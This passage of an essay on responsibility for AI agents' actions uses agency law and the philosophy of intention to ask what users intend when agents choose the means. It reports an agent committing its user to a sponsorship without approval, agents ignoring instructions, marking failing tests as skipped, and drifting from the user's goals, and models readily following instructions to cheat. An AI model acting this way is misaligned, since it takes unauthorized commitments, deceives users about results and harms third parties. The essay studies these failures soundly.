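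The sponsorship can also be described in more than one way. Heyneman's agent arranged access to Davos, as he had asked, by committing him to a five-figure payment. He could be the author of the arrangement without being the author of the commitment, unless the authority he gave the agent covered spending that much.

Garcia-Godinez separates blame for such actions from the duty to compensate. Both parties are to blame, because the action needed both of them, though either may have an excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't their fault. If the proxy stayed within the proxy power, the principal has to compensate the people harmed. If the proxy exceeded it, the proxy is the action's author and has to compensate the principal, although the principal may still be liable for poor supervision.

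It is difficult to hold users to a standard of supervision when an agent acts while they are asleep. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring, a conventional way to deal with wayward agents, may not work well for AI agents because they operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

### Can software be a proxy?

Garcia-Godinez requires both the principal and the proxy to be agents, meaning individuals or groups that can act intentionally on the basis of autonomous decisions. A dog can't be its owner's proxy, because nobody can authorize a dog to do anything. The proxy also has to accept the role rather than serve as a mere instrument, and its reason for acting is the obligation it took on when it accepted.

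An AI agent comes closer to meeting this condition than a dog does. It can follow an instruction in ordinary language, compare several ways of carrying it out and pick one. Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to acting intentionally, and computer scientists use the word "agent" without meaning to settle the matter. (Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium held that May about the tension between the two uses of the word.)

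Even if AI agents act intentionally, it is harder to see how one could accept a role in Garcia-Godinez's sense. Accepting means taking on obligations, including the obligation to compensate the principal for overstepping, and Heyneman's agent had nothing to compensate him with. On this account, today's AI agents probably aren't proxies. Garcia-Godinez doesn't discuss whether AI agents can be proxies, but in his example of a client who hires an IT company to put in place an AI technology, which then breaks data protection rules, the proxy is the company rather than the technology.

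The company that makes a user's AI agent is probably not her proxy, even though it can accept obligations and pay compensation. A proxy has to carry out the action intentionally, and presumably nobody at Tasklet, which made Heyneman's agent, knew about the sponsorship that night.

Other writers apply the idea to software when discussing whether online platforms should let people do through an AI agent what they could do by hand. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who delegates her powers to an AI agent is exercising her own autonomy, and that the entitlement the agent uses is still hers. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls AI agents "account-level proxies", whose authority comes entirely from the account holder's permission. Whether the software can accept a role hardly matters here, because the user's own rights decide the question. It matters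 more when the agent makes promises. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't settle who is responsible for the commitments that statements and promises create.

Even if AI agents can't be proxies, users may still be responsible for what the agents do. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program can't be an agent in common law, because it isn't a person with rights and obligations. It is the instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and a malfunction has the same consequences for the user even if nobody could have anticipated it.

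This makes it risky for a user to argue that the AI was never her agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the two arguments principals usually make to escape liability: that there was no agency relationship, and that the agent exceeded its authority. If DeMott is right, a user can easily win the first argument, but she then loses the second, because a tool like a fax machine has no authority to exceed. Air Canada was in a similar position when its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer, and the airline was still liable.

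DeMott was writing in about 2006, when an "electronic agent" was a program that traded within limits fixed in advance. A system that finds a Swiss businessman and negotiates with him overnight is much less like a fax machine. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) agree with DeMott that such systems are fundamentally software and that agency law should not be applied to them directly. They propose that engineers use agency law as a list of problems to solve, such as how to limit what an agent can commit its user to.

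Ludwig's account may leave room for a compromise. Status functions can belong to objects, such as a royal seal, as well as to people. Users and the people they deal with could likewise come to accept an AI agent's "agreed" as the user's commitment, even if the software can't hold a role or accept anything. Both sides would have to know how much such a message could commit the user to. Probably no such shared understanding yet covers five-figure sponsorships.

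### Implied authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law that judges often consult, has a rule about the means human agents may use. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reproduces, gives an agent authority to do what the principal has designated or implied. It also authorizes "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. Lawyers call authority that nobody spelled out *implied* authority. For example, someone who has agreed to drive a package across the country can buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

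Desai and Riedl give a less obvious example. At three in the afternoon, an employer tells her assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had authority to choose FedEx, given the urgency and the lack of instructions. They also cite a court decision that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

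Section 2.02 concerns what someone else can do in a person's name, and it doesn't require that person to intend anything. It is therefore not a legal version of the saying that whoever wills the end wills the means, though it can look like one. Broome's Instrumental Requirement concerns whether one person's attitudes fit together. The employer's attitudes can fit together even if she never thinks about couriers, because she expects her assistant to choose one.

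Section 2.02 also covers more means than Broome's requirement does. FedEx wasn't a necessary means, because the document could have gone by any of the three services. Broome's requirement therefore wouldn't apply to it even if the employer had been choosing the service herself. Section 2.02 covers incidental means too, provided that the agent's view of what the principal wants is reasonable.

Reasonableness depends on what the agent knows, whereas Broome's conditions depend on what the principal believes. Suppose the founder has told her human assistant never to agree to a sponsorship. That evening, she comes to believe that a sponsorship is her only way to speak at Davos, and that she will get one only if she decides on it that night. Coherence now requires her to intend the sponsorship, give up Davos or revise a belief. Her assistant, who has heard nothing of this, still has no authority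 to buy a sponsorship.

Authority can also outlast the principal's intention. Suppose instead that she had told the assistant to buy a sponsorship, and at midnight she gives up on Davos and goes to bed without telling him. She no longer intends to speak there, so she can't be incoherent for not intending the means. But according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so the assistant still has authority to sign the agreement at one in the morning. Garcia-Godinez seems more lenient towards principals. In one of his examples, a spokesperson reveals a price before hearing that her company has forbidden her to discuss prices. The company may argue that it isn't liable because she exceeded her amended authority.

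One of the casebook's exercises shows why the agent's own understanding matters. Anne, a photographer's business manager, has authority to endorse and deposit his cheques, and she believes her authority goes no further. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back stating that endorsing it releases the magazine from all claims. Anne can't deposit the cheque without endorsing it. But since she doesn't believe the photographer has consented to her giving up his claims, under the Restatement's test she has no actual authority to do so. An act that an agent's job requires can therefore have a legal effect that her authority doesn't cover.

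### Would a human assistant have had authority to agree to the sponsorship?

A human assistant with Heyneman's instructions could reasonably have written to strangers, and perhaps paid for a few coffees. Agreeing to the sponsorship is much harder to see as reasonable. The request suggested that Heyneman would settle for meetings, which are usually free, and the assistant could have asked him in the morning. Choosing FedEx cost the employer an extra $75, while the sponsorship would have cost about $31,000.

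The answer could change if Heyneman had given broader instructions. Desai and Riedl note that a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it later, but the agent's acts still bind him if they were reasonable. Even wide discretion has limits, as in their example of an AI agent that is supposed to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake but buys a ticket to Japan.

The law can also hold a principal to an agreement that her agent had no actual authority to make. An agent has *apparent* authority if something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that he is authorized. DeMott describes a case from 1917 in which Thomas Edison's company hired singers to perform alongside its recordings. The company told its agent to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue. He instead promised unconditional payment, which was normal in the music business, and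 the singers did not know about the restriction. The company had to honour his promise, so a principal may be bound even by means she had ruled out.

Giving someone an email account isn't enough to create this kind of authority. In a 2006 case that DeMott also discusses, a man used a Recovery Express email address to arrange to buy old railway cars for scrap. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued the company. The court held that the email address alone didn't make it reasonable to believe he could act for the company, since otherwise even a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as its president.

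These rules were made for people, and DeMott wouldn't apply them to software without changes. But if courts did apply them by analogy, a founder wouldn't authorize an AI agent to buy whatever it chose just by letting it use her email. What she had told the organizers, or led them to believe, would matter more.

### Was the sponsorship ever put to the user?

Yao uses Bratman's theory of shared plans to approach the problem. On this theory, when two people paint a house together, each intends that *they* paint it, through the other's contribution as well as his own. They adjust to each other as they go, stay committed to the job, and know all this about one another. Yao thinks AI agents don't meet these conditions but can seem to, for example by remembering what the user said and responding to corrections, so users may trust them as they would a competent partner. Yao uses the conditions to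 work out where the apparent partnership broke down.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In *pure tool use*, the user controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. In *collaborative planning*, one side directs and the other carries out the work. Usually the user sets the goal and the AI agent works out the steps, but the roles can be reversed. In 2023, for instance, a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. In *autonomous drift*, the agent replaces the user's objective with one she never endorsed. Yao's main example draws on lawsuits over companion chatbots that allegedly encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves.

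Yao applies these labels to individual steps instead of whole incidents, and wants courts to classify each step by examining the log of the interaction. They would check whether a chain of subgoals links the step to the user's objective, whether the step was within the permissions she had granted, and whether it was risky enough to need her confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or had legal consequences.

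If the log contains that chain for the sponsorship, it counts as collaborative planning. Yao thinks the crucial question is then whether the sponsorship was part of a plan about means that the user shared, or only a route "never presented for human uptake". As far as anyone has reported, nobody presented the sponsorship to him until the agent had agreed to it.

Of these tests, Yao's comes closest to testing what the user intended. It depends on whether she had a chance to adopt the means as her own, whereas a driver has authority to buy petrol even if he never mentions it to the package's owner. Still, presenting a step to someone doesn't make her intend it. The founder who clears her notifications by approving them all gives the agent her approval, and other people could reasonably hold her to it. But if she didn't read the request, she didn't intend to buy a sponsorship.

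Applying this test to every means would be exhausting. Users delegate "considerable authority over how the task is carried out", as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) puts it, and most presumably don't want to approve each web search. Yao therefore requires confirmation only for high-risk steps. An informed user can choose to relax the requirement, and may then bear more of the fault if something goes wrong. But Yao doesn't think this should give an agent blanket freedom to take legally consequential steps.

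Yao relies partly on a distinction from employment law to decide who should pay. An employer who controls how someone works is generally liable for harm that person wrongfully causes on the job. Someone who hires an independent contractor specifies only the result, and generally isn't liable for how the contractor achieves it. Heyneman specified only a result, and Yao concludes that if the agent's chosen means are wrongful, financially binding or otherwise risky, liability should fall on the company that built or deployed the agent without limits, rather than automatically on the user. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket power to sign contracts or make payments might share the fault.

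This comparison works better for accidents than for contracts. A homeowner doesn't control how an estate agent finds a buyer, and the estate agent may well be an independent contractor. But if she has authorized him to sign the contract of sale, it binds her. The Restatement makes an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs depend on control over "the manner and means" of the work, but its definition of authority contains no such condition. So leaving the means to the AI agent doesn't show that Heyneman wasn't bound by the sponsorship. The generality of his request, which Yao also stresses, is a better reason to think he wasn't bound.

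Yao and DeMott disagree more directly about drift. An employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", meaning a substantial departure from the job for his own purposes. Yao treats a drifting AI agent as if it were on a frolic, so the user's liability ends and the developer faces strict liability for a defective product. DeMott rejects this comparison because a program has no purposes of its own and remains the user's tool when it malfunctions. Courts may be reluctant to excuse the user when a drifting agent injures someone, but it also seems harsh to hold her liable for conduct unrelated to anything she asked for. The disagreement doesn't affect the sponsorship, which did serve Heyneman's objective.

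### Liability without intention

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend herself by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. She can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section, which took effect at the start of 2026.

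Suppose a user tells her AI agent to promote her bakery, and it publishes a false story about rats in the café next door. If the café sues her in California, she can't defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own. She could argue that nobody could have foreseen the story, or that the developer was more to blame. None of this would require the court to decide that she intended to spread the story. The statute doesn't mention the defendant's intentions, and it doesn't make every user liable for whatever her agent does. Yao observes that it leaves open how courts should divide responsibility between users and developers.

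Companies that provide AI tools have tried to settle part of this question by contract. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares how 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools allocate ownership, responsibility and liability, based on independent readings by two researchers. Providers consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. Anthropic's terms, for example, cover "actions" such as manipulating software, as well as text, and state that users rely on them at their own risk. The terms for Cursor, the coding tool Heyneman used, require users to defend the company against claims arising from legal violations or from content they submit.

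Treude concludes that these documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, and so equate delegating a task with using a tool. This is an interpretation of how the terms distribute responsibility. The clauses Treude quotes cover ownership, risk and payment, and they could all be enforceable even if the user had no idea what the agent was doing. Similarly, a car rental contract can make a customer pay for a scratch without implying that she meant to scratch the car.

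The terms also apply only between a provider and its users, so they don't determine what a user owes to anyone else, such as the organizers of a forum. And they were designed for assistants that people supervise closely. Treude suggests recording separately who started a task, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who used the result. With that record, a company could hold a programmer responsible for starting an agent without pretending that she had approved everything it did.

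People intentionally accept terms of service without intending all the details. Ludwig points out that someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. She intends to accept the terms, whatever they are, and is bound by a clause on page nine that she has never seen. If she skipped that page because she suspected she wouldn't like it, she still didn't intend what it contained, but she is somewhat more to blame for not knowing.

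## Can a user avoid intending the means by not asking?

A woman sells kettles online. Her main model has an average rating of 3.4 stars, and she tells an AI agent to raise it above 4 by Friday. She expects the agent to post fake reviews, but she doesn't tell it to and doesn't ask how it will raise the rating.

As with the founder's registration fee, means-end coherence doesn't require her to intend the fake reviews, because she expects the agent to post them without her deciding anything. Not asking makes little difference, since coherence wouldn't require her to intend them even if she had read the agent's full plan.

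Not asking affects the user's coherence only if the agent stops for a decision. Suppose it sends her a message saying it can't reach 4 stars without fake reviews and will wait for her answer. Reading the message would give her the beliefs that Broome's requirement depends on. She can avoid forming them by leaving the message unread, but then the rating stays where it is.

However, coherence concerns only what she *has* to intend. She may intend the fake reviews anyway, and to find out, we need a way to distinguish what people intend from what they merely expect.

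### The two bombers

Philosophers often explain this difference with two wartime pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, certain that the raid will kill just as many civilians nearby. On the usual view, the terror bomber intends the deaths as a means, while the tactical bomber only foresees them.

Many people think this is why tactical bombing can be permissible when terror bombing isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, plausible versions of this view also require that the good at stake be great enough and that the pilot try to minimise the harm. They don't imply that the tactical bomber has no responsibility for the deaths.

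The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in a lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, suggests telling the pilots apart by asking whether each would have been less willing to fly if they had thought the raid wouldn't kill any civilians.

The answer depends on what else we suppose the pilots believe. If their other beliefs stay the same, the terror bomber still thinks that the raid will break morale, so both pilots fly. If they revise everything they believe about causes and effects, the tactical bomber will reason that a raid that kills nobody can't have destroyed the factory, so both stay at home. Bennett therefore has them revise only their beliefs about what the deaths would *lead to*. The terror bomber now expects morale to hold and calls off the raid. The tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory, so he flies.

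In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Duff's simpler test is whether the action would have at least partly failed if the effect had not occurred. He applies it to a man who is desperate to leave London and boards the first available plane, knowing it is going to Manchester, a city he dislikes. The English judge Lord Bridge thought this man clearly intends to travel to Manchester. Duff disagrees, because the man would have escaped London just as well if the plane had landed in Luton. The man would intend to go to Manchester only if he had chosen the plane because it was going there.

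### Expecting an agent to cheat

The kettle seller could be like either pilot. Perhaps she thinks the agent could also reach 4 stars by writing to satisfied customers, and expects fake reviews only because agents tend to take shortcuts. Her plan would work just as well if the agent wrote to the customers instead, so she foresees the fake reviews but doesn't intend them.

Or perhaps she knows that her customers hate the kettle, and started the agent because she was counting on it to write fake positive reviews. Her plan would fail without them, so she intends them, even though she typed the same request.

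Kamm might object that people can rely on an effect without aiming at it, as the party hosts in her example rely on their friends' feeling indebted. But if this seller found that her agent was honest, she might well look for a less scrupulous one. Kamm, following Bratman, counts trying another way when one fails among the signs of intention.

The seller might still say that she intended only for shoppers to see five-star reviews, and would have been delighted if the reviews had been true. Bennett makes a similar argument about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over and so, strictly speaking, needn't intend them to die. Bennett concludes that the idea of intending something as a means faces serious problems. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

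Duff suggests that people intend whatever is inseparable from what they are aiming at. Someone who beheads Pat to test a new guillotine can't say that he didn't intend to kill Pat. Duff admits he is unsure where to draw this line, but the seller seems to intend the fake reviews. Any customer reviews that an AI agent writes by itself are fake, so if she is counting on it to write some, she is counting on fake reviews.

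Even a seller who merely foresees the fake reviews may have to answer for them. Duff distinguishes what people intend from what they bring about *intentionally*, which also includes expected effects that give them a reason not to act. Someone who walks across a snowy lawn knows he will leave footprints, and normally nobody would ask him to justify them. But if there was a reason to leave the snow untouched, he marked it intentionally and owes an explanation, even though he only wanted to get to the other side. Fake reviews mislead shoppers, which is a reason not to use the agent, so a seller who is sure it will post them brings them about intentionally. Duff leaves open whether this also applies to harms people think are probable but not certain. Someone who thinks a harm is merely possible is at worst reckless.

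The seller might try to protect herself by telling the agent not to post fake reviews. Duff discusses a terrorist who gives a warning about her bomb but believes that it will probably kill someone anyway. If anyone dies, she has partly failed, unlike a bomber who takes no precautions. Duff thinks that whether she has killed intentionally depends partly on how adequate her precautions were. If the seller expects the agent to ignore her instruction, it is as inadequate a precaution as a warning phoned in a minute before the explosion.

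### Delegating a die roll

People might prefer to give a machine a vague goal because it spares them from telling it to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this idea with a game in which people in the US reported die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. The ten rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60.

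The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them through one of three interfaces. In a second study, with 801 people, those who had an interface could choose whether to use it. The table counts only the people who used it and those who had no machine. The honesty rates were very similar in both studies.

| Who or what guided the reports | What participants did | People (study 1, study 2) | Share who were honest |
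|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll themselves | 152, 205 | About 95% |
| Rules | Chose which number the machine should report for each possible roll | 142, 104 | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | 150, 103 | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial somewhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153, 99 | About 15% |

People who cheated by writing rules had to state the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the roll was a two, while people who used the dial never had to mention a false report. Köbis and colleagues argue that vaguer interfaces make people feel more comfortable cheating because they can more plausibly deny that they meant to.

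Bennett's question suggests that some of these denials would be false. The machine could increase the payment only by misreporting the rolls. Suppose a participant understood this and set the dial to "profit" to get the extra money. If she had believed that the reports would be accurate, she would have expected no extra money and would have had no reason to choose that setting. She therefore intended the false reports, though she never asked for them. We can infer less from a person's goal about what she intends when there are honest ways to achieve it, as there may be with the kettle's rating.

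The experiments don't show how many participants were like her, because the researchers classified people by their settings and not by what they had in mind. The dial had seven notches. Only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, and the five notches in the middle counted as partial cheating. Someone who chose the middle because accuracy and profit both sounded good would have counted as a partial cheat. People who set the dial at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or about 14 per cent, which is close to the observed rate.

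The difference between 75 and 15 per cent may partly reflect how the interfaces work, rather than how many people intended to cheat. This doesn't mean that people chose at random. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, and the dial results held when they relabelled its ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

Köbis and colleagues also expected more people to use the machine when the interface was vague, but about half used it whichever interface they had. If many participants had been looking for an excuse to cheat, more of them should have used the machine when it had the dial.

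A third study came closer to measuring intention. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and a machine, then indicated what they had meant each to report for ten rolls. By their own account, people intended some cheating in 25 per cent of the instructions, about as often as with the rules. Independent raters saw cheating in 40 per cent. Some writers may have hidden their intentions, or the raters may have read dishonesty into careless wording. The people who used the dial didn't report what they had meant.

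In a supplementary study, people saw agents' past reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Somebody who picks an agent *because* it inflates its reports is like the seller who counts on fake reviews.

Machines also followed instructions to cheat more often than humans did. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4 and three other language models from 2023 and 2024 complied about 95 per cent of the time with the die rolls and 60 per cent of the time in a similar game about tax evasion. Humans complied only 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though they could earn a bonus for following instructions. A user who hinted that one of those models should cheat therefore had less reason to hope for a refusal than an employer who gives a human assistant the same hint.

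### How observers judge the user

Other people do seem to put less blame on users who set only the goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which people in the UK and the US read stories about a human user and an AI system that both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame. One experiment, with about 160 people, compared three versions of the story.

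| Who chose what | Blame for user | Blame for AI | User as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Users who left the means to the AI got much less blame than those who ordered the hacking, but still a fair amount. They got barely more blame than users who hadn't set the goal, so the remaining blame probably had little to do with the goal.

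The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that made plans and a separate tool that carried them out. Blame for a user who had set only the goal fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Ratings of this user also fell when the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, even though the user now left the AI unsupervised. What a user intends can't depend on how many parts her AI system has, so these ratings are a poor guide to intention. The kettle seller's case is also different, because she expects her agent to cheat, while the user in the experiment asked only for money and not for anything illegal.

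Asking people directly what the seller intended might not work much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe finding that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. For example, if someone diverts a runaway trolley towards a worker to save a rare wildflower, we may be tempted to say he intended to kill the worker. We may be less inclined to say this if he did it to save five people. Similarly, someone who despises fake reviews may be too quick to conclude that the seller intended them.

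### What users can expect

Whether users foresee that an agent will cheat depends partly on what they have seen agents do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. It found 4,367 posts describing such failures and sorted 6,623 separate examples into 23 categories.

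In 7.5 per cent of the examples, the agent acted outside the task, and in 4.2 per cent it took a consequential step without asking. Another 1.9 per cent involved what the study calls deceptive optimization, where the agent appears to succeed without doing what the user wanted. One user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. Agents ignored explicit instructions in 13 per cent of the examples, so telling an agent not to cheat may not be enough. These percentages are shares of the failures that people chose to write about, so they don't show how often agents fail.

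The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom considered five of the categories. Only 4 of the 17 people asked about deceptive optimization had experienced it. The failures that people considered most serious were generally also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Before seeing any examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure from their own experience.

Many users who don't expect an agent to cheat are therefore probably not avoiding the question. They may never have noticed an agent cheating, or may have forgotten it. A user who has already caught her agent skipping tests is more likely to be avoiding the question.

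### Staying ignorant on purpose

Suppose the seller isn't sure what her agent is doing, but the kettle's rating has started to rise suspiciously fast. The agent keeps a log of its actions, which she doesn't open because she would rather not know. Lawyers call this willful ignorance. Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, argues that willful ignorance and self-deception are different psychological conditions. The seller can still suspect the truth while avoiding the log, whereas a self-deceived seller might have persuaded herself that people had started to like the kettle.

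Courts often treat willfully ignorant people as if they had known the facts, on the grounds that they are equally culpable. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch calls this practice a kind of pretence, because the defendants really are ignorant, and asks what principle could justify it.

Even if the courts are right to treat the seller as though she knew what was in the log, it doesn't follow that she intends the fake reviews. The tactical bomber *knows* that civilians will die and still doesn't intend their deaths. The seller may still have to justify using the agent despite the fake reviews, and not having looked is no justification.

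People sometimes have good reasons to stay ignorant. In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), Deborah Hellman argues that lawyers and doctors can be justified in avoiding knowledge of whether a client or patient is telling the truth. On her view, choosing to stay ignorant is culpable only when the choice is unjustified. A recruiter might similarly have an AI agent hide applicants' names and photographs so that they don't influence her. The kettle seller has no such justification if she avoids the log only because she might have to act on what she finds there.

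### Is deliberate ignorance a conditional intention?

Someone might reply that the seller is worse than the tactical bomber, because she has left the agent free to post fake reviews if it needs them. On this view, she has a conditional intention that the agent cheat if honest methods fail. Someone who intends to take a taxi if it rains has already settled what to do in that case, even if she hopes it will stay dry. The founder who was asleep while her agent bought a sponsorship hadn't settled anything about sponsorships, because she hadn't thought of them. But the seller has thought about fake reviews, or she wouldn't be avoiding the log.

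This describes some users well. We can adapt Bennett's question to find out which ones. If the seller had believed that the agent would give up rather than post a fake review, would she have been less likely to use it? If so, the fake reviews were her backup plan, and she intended them on the condition that honest methods failed, even though she didn't ask about them.

But she might have been just as happy to use an agent that never cheated. Perhaps she is avoiding the log because she would feel obliged to stop the agent if she read it. She would then be like a father who doesn't ask whether there will be alcohol at his daughter's party, because he would have to forbid her to go. He has avoided deciding whether she may drink if someone offers her a beer.

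The fact that the seller would let the agent carry on if she read the log also doesn't show that she intends the means it chose. A dinner guest might accept a second slice of cake if offered one, but that doesn't mean he already intends to eat it.

These two sellers might give the agent the same request and leave the same log unopened, but a conditional intention can require further steps. Suppose the agent can post fake reviews only from spare email accounts, which it can't open itself and doesn't need for anything else. One seller intends it to post fake reviews if honest methods fail, and believes it will be able to do so only if she decides to open the accounts now. To be coherent, she must intend to open them or change her intention or her belief. A seller who merely suspects that the agent will cheat doesn't face this requirement and would have no reason to open the accounts.
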